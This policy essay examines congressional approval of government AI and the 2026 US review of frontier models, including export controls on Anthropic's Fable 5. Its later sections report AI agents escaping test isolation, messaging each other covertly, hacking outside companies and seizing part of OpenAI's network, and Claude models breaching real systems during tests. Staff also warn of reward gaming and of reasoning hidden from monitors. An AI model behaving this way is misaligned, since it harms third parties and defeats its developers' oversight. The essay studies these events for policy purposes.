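The Los Angeles case suggests that human refusal is a weaker check than O'Keefe implies, at least when superiors give a legal reason for the order. But people can also be witnesses, and much of what the court knew came from the testimony of Sherman and an Army staff officer. An AI system might leave a fuller record than any soldier's memory, or it might hide what it did, as O'Keefe fears.

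Whether AI would remove the check, as O'Keefe claims, depends on how developers build it and how many people it replaces. He says only that government AI *could* be unwaveringly obedient if nobody requires otherwise, which seems right. Developers can also train models to refuse, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government may not want to buy such a model. Software that drafts memos for 500 prosecutors replaces none of them, so all 500 can still refuse.

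### AI that follows the law

An alternative is to build the refusal into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their boss into trouble. Engineers would train the agent to read and reason about the law as it stands, above all constitutional and criminal law, and to decline illegal orders, rather than program in each statute. The agent would have to pass a test of lawfulness before an agency could use it in a dangerous role.

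One argument for requiring Congress's approval, instead of relying on lawsuits, uses the example of a prison warden who secretly cuts off a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under that statute and the state may be immune.

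O'Keefe still thinks law-following AI is not enough by itself. The law has gaps, capable AI systems will be good at finding them, and using a gap is legal by definition. People also dispute who decides what the law is. The executive branch issues legal interpretations that bind its own staff, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject them. In Los Angeles, an agent that deferred to the Defense Department's lawyers would have helped with crowd control.

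The article considers having the agent predict what a court would decide, but such predictions can be unstable. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that the president had unlawfully taken command of California's National Guard. Three appeals judges suspended the ruling because they thought the president would probably win. In October 2026, the same three judges ruled 2–1 against him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). An agent predicting carefully could have reached opposite answers in different months.

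Developers also may not be able to make AI reliably lawful. Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises this doubt in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, and *Law-Following AI* itself acknowledges that current training methods provide no strong guarantee.

O'Keefe argues for approving each system separately because no statute can specify good AI behavior in advance. Developers want their models to have something like good character in situations that no rule anticipates, and Congress cannot usefully write "good character" into a law. That is true, but many abuses are easy to describe. Congress could forbid agencies to use party membership to choose whom to investigate, and O'Keefe agrees that government AI needs clear rules like that. Since such rules leave gaps, his argument supports requiring approval in addition to them.

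He also argues that judging a particular system is easier than writing a general rule. In one respect an AI system is even easier to judge than a nominee, because evaluators can run it through thousands of invented cases, including orders to break the law. But a major model update roughly amounts to replacing the approved system with a different one under the same name, a problem that doesn't arise with nominees. And if a model can tell a test from real use, its good behavior in front of Congress may be weak evidence of how it will behave later.

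### Approving a system that finds crimes

Suppose O'Keefe's hypothetical system for merging government data and recommending prosecutions finds 5,000 provable offenses in a district where prosecutors can handle only 500. A malicious administration could choose to prosecute 500 political opponents, all of them guilty, and the software could still have a perfect accuracy score. O'Keefe points out that defendants rarely succeed in arguing that prosecutors singled them out.

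Congress would therefore have to ask how the system selects people as well as how often it is right. The conditions below are invented, but most are of the kinds O'Keefe suggests.

| What Congress would ask | A condition it could impose |
|---|---|
| Which records does the system use? | No tax or health records without a court order |
| Who can search for a named person? | Only listed career officials, with a log of every search |
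| Does it treat political groups alike? | Tests on pairs of files that differ only in party or donations |
| Who decides which cases come first? | A fixed ranking, with written reasons for each departure |
| What may the agency change later? | Security fixes, but no new kinds of investigation |
| Who would notice abuse? | Monthly reports to both parties' committee staff |
| How long does approval last? | Two years, or until the agency breaks a condition |

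The question about records matters even if the government obtained them all lawfully. When the research institute Data & Society (2025) objected to officials merging federal databases, it pointed out that tax law forbids even tax agency employees to open returns except in very specific circumstances, and that patients give Medicare their health data to get care.

The test on paired files would show whether the software was biased. If the software flagged 300 of 10,000 invented Republicans and 420 of 10,000 otherwise identical Democrats, Congress should send it back. But the test would not detect an official who used unbiased software to search only for political opponents. The search log would show this, but a congressional majority that supports the president may not object, so the minority's staff should get the log too.

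### Two older statutes

O'Keefe cites the Posse Comitatus Act as a model for the ban. Like the ban, the Act is a general prohibition that only express legal authority can lift, and it carries a penalty of up to two years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, updated in 2018, found only a handful of known prosecutions in 140 years and attributed compliance mostly to the military's self-restraint. This is a problem for the analogy, because O'Keefe expects AI to remove the restraint that human staff provide.

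The Posse Comitatus Act also has many exceptions. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* counts 26 statutes that let the military enforce the law in some circumstances. The act usually does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, even when the president requested their mission and the federal government is paying for it.

Officials can also get around a ban by describing the banned activity in different words. In Los Angeles, an Army representative coached federal agencies to ask for "protection" instead of "security" and to write "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". An agency that wanted an unapproved AI investigator could call it a data-quality tool.

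The courts were slow to help. In September 2025 the district court ruled that the deployment had broken the act and ordered the government to stop the violations, but the appeals court paused the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*. The troops left Los Angeles in December. The appeals court's decision against the president came ten months later and concerned a different question, whether he could take command of the Guard.

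Still, the act affected what soldiers did, and a law can influence thousands of routine decisions even if prosecutors almost never use it. The same coaching email told agencies that troops could carry out only requests that fit the word "protection". A Marine who handcuffed a veteran outside a federal building did not question him and handed him over to federal officers after about 25 minutes.

O'Keefe's other comparison is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Prosecutors have apparently never won a conviction under it, but agencies generally obey it, even sending hundreds of thousands of employees home when funding lapses. A likely reason is that federal payments involve many people and leave records that auditors can check.

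Congress could strengthen the approval requirement by also forbidding agencies to spend money on unapproved deployments. A big AI system needs contracts and computing power, so there would be a financial trail. The ban would be weaker for software that an agency has already bought for a permitted use, because switching a general-purpose model from summarizing letters to choosing suspects might cost almost nothing extra.

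Neither statute gives much power to people harmed by a violation. The Brennan Center wants Congress to let injured people sue under the Posse Comitatus Act and to keep illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. *Law-Following AI* similarly suggests that an AI agent's official actions should be void unless the agent had first been shown to follow the law. Such rules would make O'Keefe's ban much stronger. The Justice Department works for the president and might never charge an official for violating the ban, but a defendant facing prison has a strong reason to raise the violation in court.

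### Gridlock, loyal majorities and loopholes

O'Keefe accepts that it is reasonable to worry about gridlock and about polarization weakening the government's ability to do its job. He replies that automating the executive branch without more congressional oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. The historical point doesn't help his case much, since rations are much easier to understand than a frontier model. A better reply is that under a default ban, a deadlocked Congress leaves human staff in charge. That outcome is tolerable unless criminals and foreign governments are using AI to outpace those staff.

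The ban would have to become law, and a president who wanted obedient AI could veto it. Even the incoming Democratic majorities would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto. The proposal is therefore hardest to enact when the country most needs it. The best chance of passing it may come under a president who expects the other party to win the next election.

A Congress controlled by the president's party could approve all high-risk government AI in a single sentence, perhaps in a must-pass spending bill. O'Keefe concedes that one Congress cannot require later ones to demand detailed proposals. Minority staff in the research office could expose a bad system but not block it. Forty-one senators could block its approval, as long as most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Even a loyal majority would have to vote in public, which would leave its members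 more exposed than an agency official who signs a risk assessment.

The research office is O'Keefe's sensible answer to the lack of expertise, though he doubts that staff alone would wake Congress from its "slumber". The office would also depend heavily on tests run by the executive branch, which wants approval. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring that its own staff have access to the system itself.

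The exemption for testing is a more tempting loophole. O'Keefe says Congress must define "testing and development" carefully and considers this manageable, but it may be harder than he suggests because a realistic test of a crime-finding system uses real people's records and produces real suspects. Congress could limit how many people a test covers and for how long. It could also bar investigators from using any lead that a test produced, which would remove most of the incentive to misuse the exemption.

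O'Keefe does not discuss emergencies. Suppose terrorists have released a pathogen and the FBI wants to use an unapproved system to look for them that night. Congress could include an emergency exception that lasts, say, 14 days and requires immediate notice to the leaders of both parties. Without such an exception, officials might claim an inherent power to act. The Defense Department has long claimed an emergency authority to use troops against sudden, large-scale unrest, and no court has tested it.

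Updates would be a constant problem. O'Keefe would let Congress allow routine changes, such as security fixes and better interfaces, and forbid riskier new uses. But the most important change is often a new underlying model, which can alter the system's behavior everywhere at once. Developers release new models several times a year, and Congress has trouble passing one defense bill in that time. Requiring a vote on every new model would therefore leave agencies stuck with old ones. Congress could instead let a new model be used if it passed the tests accepted for the old one, but someone outside the agency that wants the update should decide whether it passed.

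### Which dangers it would reach

The proposal is meant to prevent the federal executive from abusing state power. A president who wanted to replace investigators or prosecutors with obedient software would have to ask Congress or break the law. The proposal might also reduce the risk that the government loses control of one of its AI systems, since Congress could demand proof that operators can shut a system down before giving it any power over people's liberty.

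The proposed ban covers only the executive branch of the federal government, so it would not apply to state and local police. O'Keefe did not design it for private misuse, such as a terrorist using a commercial model to make a biological weapon. It also would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because no agency was using the models.

The proposal would also do less about the other two dangers in the Forethought report. To catch a secret loyalty, congressional staff would have to find something that a skilled developer had hidden. And a company's leaders could keep their strongest model for themselves. If no agency deployed it, Congress would have nothing to approve.

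## Government approval of new frontier models

Unlike O'Keefe's proposal, licensing would restrict which models companies can build or sell. The United States has had a version of licensing since June 2026, although Congress never voted on it.

### The 2023 proposal

Government approval of new frontier models was proposed before it was practiced. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including O'Keefe, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worried that dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, that developers could not reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and that the capabilities would spread. They wanted regulators to oversee the setting of safety standards and developers to register and report to the government. They also wanted some way to make developers comply. The strictest way they discussed was to require a license to deploy a model, and perhaps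 to train one.

That paper, which predates every model discussed below, proposed setting standards first: a risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, a release decision based on the results, and monitoring afterward. A license would then enforce those standards. In 2026 the government started restricting models before it had published any standards to enforce.

### From Mythos to the June executive order

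In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic did not need any official's approval to withhold the model from the public and give selected companies and agencies access so that they could repair their own systems first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this program, called Project Glasswing.

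The White House was already considering reviews of new models, and an early draft order would have made them mandatory. President Trump planned to sign a later version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in the postponed version.

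Under the signed White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order might therefore not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens.

A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports often described this as 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date for public release and never defines a trusted partner, so a model could stay with the chosen partners indefinitely. The order makes participation voluntary, disclaims any licensing requirement, and gives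 nobody a right they could enforce in court.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded of the two, had been public for three days. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit seeking records about the new policy. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

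*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account, as given by Sacks. A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that Sacks said could help make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused.

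Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said that testers, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, as with any other model.

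Neither account settles the matter, but both sides accept that someone got Fable to find software flaws that its safeguards might have kept it from finding. They disagree about how much that matters, which is hard to judge because defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable took little capability away from attackers. But finding a few easy vulnerabilities is a weak test, because the same technique might have exposed much worse flaws, in other software, that GPT-5.5 would have missed.

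The government's reasons were also not entirely consistent. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Fixing one jailbreak would not have dealt with that concern.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing that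 his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not explain in that statement what the analysis had found.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like the government "picking the customers".

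OpenAI could legally have refused, but after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, refusing would have been a large risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presents the two cases as confirming its author's earlier prediction that the voluntary order would work as involuntary preapproval.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by August 3 and decided not to publish it, although an official acknowledged it was not classified. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People briefed on the meetings described the contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define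 those capabilities or risks. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials, rather than one office, would take part in the review.

In early September OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and Altman called the process "productive". Outsiders can't check that, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by Gizmodo, reported that officials also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to pause its public reports on models.

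Protect Democracy is asking for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It is not asking for the exact hacking tests, which there is good reason to keep secret, because developers who knew them could train their models to do badly on them. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

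### Who decided, and how to object

| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | Evidence | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the Mythos preview (April) | Anthropic | Its own tests | Its own judgment | None for customers |
| Restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 12) | Commerce secretary | A reported jailbreak | None published | A license application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| Let some organizations use Mythos 5 (June 26) | Federal agencies | Not public | None published | None announced for those left out |
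| Limit GPT-5.6 (June 26) | OpenAI, at the government's request | A preview of the model for officials | None published | No order to challenge |
| Lift the controls (June 30) | Commerce secretary | Two weeks of work with Anthropic | None published | Not needed by Anthropic |
| Allow the broad release of GPT-5.6 (July 8) | The administration | Not public | None published | None announced |
| Review new models (since August) | Several officials | Up to 30 days' access | Advanced and risky, without clear definitions | No enforceable right |

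The grounds for a lawsuit are narrow because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control statute from the usual court review of agency action. A company generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Even a company with a good case might prefer to negotiate, since Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

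The administration also added self-regulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes an accord that Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on September 29. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

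On December 3, officials and the companies agreed that the companies are to have the internal team and the auditor by December 31 and aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of this requires a government approver. A developer can also decide not to release a model. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reported that OpenAI held back Astra 6.1 the day before the signing because the model had failed its internal safety tests.

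### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the department privately tells a company that it needs a license to export a particular item, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce regularly uses these letters to control semiconductor exports to China but had never issued one this broad.

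Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In it, Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the order instead covered all foreign nationals, so users in countries such as France lost access too. Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

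The larger question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule plausibly covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. An ordinary user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

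Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would work, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. But this would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters don't work, which is what the two sides disagree about.

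In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The vote suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on them, and a future secretary could use the same legal theory again.

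### Approval before release and free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and submit to prompt review by a judge. If releasing a model counts as speech, neither the June letter nor the framework, as far as outsiders know, comes close to meeting those conditions.

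One precedent involves export controls. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down licensing rules that had kept the mathematician Daniel Bernstein from freely publishing encryption source code. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court decided. Programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody reads a model's weights, so the weights have a weaker claim to protection than the algorithms behind them or the text that people write with a model's help.

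The reason for a restriction also affects how strictly courts would review it. Courts might be fairly lenient toward a rule against releasing models that can break into power grids, because it concerns what a model does. They would apply the strictest test if officials made approval depend on a model's answers about politics. Officials could not easily avoid this problem by making their requests informally, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them.

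In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, regards the First Amendment as the most important legal question in the field. He wants people outside the big developers to bring cases, but expects national security issues to make them hard to win. He also expects AI safety advocates to worry that a broad victory could endanger the milder regulation he supports.

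### What Congress could enact

Two days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have legal power to stop dangerous releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment", as quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. That concern is fair for any required testing that a small developer would struggle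 to afford.

Two bills introduced on July 23 contain parts of such a system. One, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The evaluators would need a license and would get broad immunity from lawsuits, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Their reports to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might not learn why an evaluator was satisfied. An audit alone isn't a permission rule, because a company that fails one can still release the model unless someone has the power to stop it.

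The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies release models without government approval but would allow the government to stop them afterward. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the bill after the Hugging Face break-in. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow them, suspend them or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so when a system can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation, the Washington Examiner reports in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

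The Center for American Progress would give the president only a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule the president. The Center wants these safeguards to cover both open-weight and closed models. It also wants them to apply whatever legal authority an administration uses, which would prevent a future secretary from avoiding them by returning to export controls.

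These proposals would combine fairly well. Licensed evaluators would supply the evidence, the power Amodei proposes would apply before release, the kill switch would deal with dangers that appear later, and the courts would hear appeals. The hardest part is setting the standard, because "unacceptable risks" is too vague to apply until someone decides, for example, how much a model may help a novice attacker. Congress could let an agency set such thresholds, but the courts would probably expect Congress to delegate a power this large clearly.

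LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

### The case against licensing

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that export controls work only when inspectors have something physical to track. People sign up for a cloud model with an email address. They can hide their location with cheap software, and an American can forward the answers to anyone. The June order cut off foreign users only because Anthropic cut off everyone. R Street's argument is a strong objection to restricting access by nationality but a weaker one to licensing, because blocking a model's release doesn't require checking who its users are.

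R Street also objects that Commerce singled out a company the administration was already fighting and did nothing about GPT-5.5. Now that one administration has used the power this way, any later one can do the same to a developer it finds inconvenient. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Published criteria and court review would address much of these objections, and R Street says it wants durable, predictable frameworks.

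Even the best-drafted statute would have to deal with vulnerabilities, because all software has flaws that somebody will find after release. Anthropic has warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. An approver therefore has to accept some known risk, and will be blamed when something goes wrong. This is likely to make officials ask for more tests and more time.

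Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The size of the effect depends on the kind of delay. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and each one waits 30 days for review. After two years and eight models, customers get the latest model one month late, not eight, because the developer keeps working during the reviews. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones (an invented figure), customers would lose a sixth of that lead. A review with no deadline could shrink the lead far more, as could losing revenue that would have paid for the next model.

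Foreign customers also have to consider whether the US government will cut them off. The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of the offer, according to Chatham House. R Street expects such episodes to push other countries toward building their own models. Chatham House adds that shutting out allied governments' AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks.

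Licensing may also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Just Security notes that the June order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Smaller companies outside the framework don't have to wait for a review, but they may miss early access to the strongest models, and they can't prepare for rules they have never seen.

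## What approval does not cover and what approvers cannot know

Federal agency rules apply when an official wants to use a model, and release reviews apply when a company wants to publish one. Before either happens, a developer may spend months training the model, testing it and using it inside the company. Critics of permission rules argue that much of the danger arises during those months, and that an approver who examined the model could not reliably tell whether it was safe.

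### Danger before release

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's products. During training runs in May and June, AI agents that should have worked separately found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. In July, OpenAI gave the research model hacking exercises, some of which may have had no solution. Agents running the model broke into other companies' systems to look for answers, then took control of part of OpenAI's research network.

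One OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorized activity in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and testing resumed. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after a security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

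An official who approves releases would have had no reason to look at this model. Approval also did not stop agents running GPT-5.6 Sol from playing a smaller part in the break-in, days after the administration had allowed the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Customers get OpenAI's models with safety instructions, filters and other controls that the company had left out of the test. Approval of the product was therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do in the laboratory.

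After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations, beginning in April. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, the test machines had internet access although the prompt told Claude that they did not. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. In Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, suspects that other top companies have had incidents that they missed or kept quiet. That is speculation, but Anthropic found its own cases only because it searched its records.

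Both companies had left out some safeguards in order to measure what the models could do, and approvers need that kind of evidence. A rule that requires more testing before release would therefore lead to more runs like these, and could add to the danger unless it also governed how companies run the tests.

Some of the people who build these systems think the problem is getting worse. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes their two main concerns. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the rewards and bypass guardrails. The second is that models increasingly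 conceal their reasoning, sometimes behind explanations that would satisfy a human monitor.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that anonymous sources described tests in which unreleased models were difficult or at times impossible to control. Outsiders can't check these accounts, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed them in the replies that IBTimes UK quotes, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

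Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Under a rule that applies only at release, approvers would never review such a model, even if it were the most capable in the world. The harder it is to get a release approved, the more attractive it becomes to keep a model internal. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use also carry risks.

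An unreleased model can also be stolen, and a thief who copies its weights has a working model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare AI approval with the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and point out that nobody is likely to seize a failed drug and put it to another use.

### Moving approval earlier

Governments could respond by requiring permission sooner, as drug regulators already do. Carpenter and Ezell note that every drug under study in the United States must have an approved status as an investigational drug, long before anyone can sell it. A government could likewise require a developer to get its testing facilities approved before it runs dangerous models in them, which would be milder than licensing training itself.

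The approver could not know how capable a future model will be, but an inspector could check whether test machines can reach the internet, whether anyone monitors the agents and who has the power to stop a run. Those were the things that went wrong in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it refined its monitors with hindsight, so the estimate may be too favorable. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could make rules like these conditions of a permit.

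No official could approve 141,006 test runs one by one, so approval would have to be a permit for a facility and its procedures. An inspector checking the facility would have caught Anthropic's mistake by testing the internet connection. It is less clear that an inspection would have caught OpenAI's problem, because the company had tested its isolation system and the agents got past it using flaws that nobody knew about.

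Two state laws already apply to developers' internal use of AI, but neither requires permission for it. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to Brookings, it must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft.

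The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see these assessments because legislators removed them from the disclosure requirements (California State Assembly, 2025). Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

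New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It requires companies to manage the catastrophic risks of internal use and to secure unreleased weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with*. Companies will send their summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and when they report a serious incident, they must state whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

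These are disclosure duties, so a company could report an alarming risk and carry on with the work. Officials also depend on the company's own account of the risk. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, quotes California's report on frontier AI, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification.

Lawmakers have also made exceptions for tests, even though the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. New York will require a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. That exception is sensible and narrow, and a hacking exercise probably would not qualify for it. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act has a much wider one. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging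 Face*, the bill would require incident reports only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which would seem to exclude the breach its sponsors cite. The bill's draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

The federal review framework restricts internal use only briefly, by limiting employees' access to a model while officials examine it. Permission rules could therefore be extended to the whole period before release, and the states have done some of the groundwork by requiring companies to assess the risk. But companies in the United States do not currently need approval to use a frontier model internally.

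### What makes drug trials work

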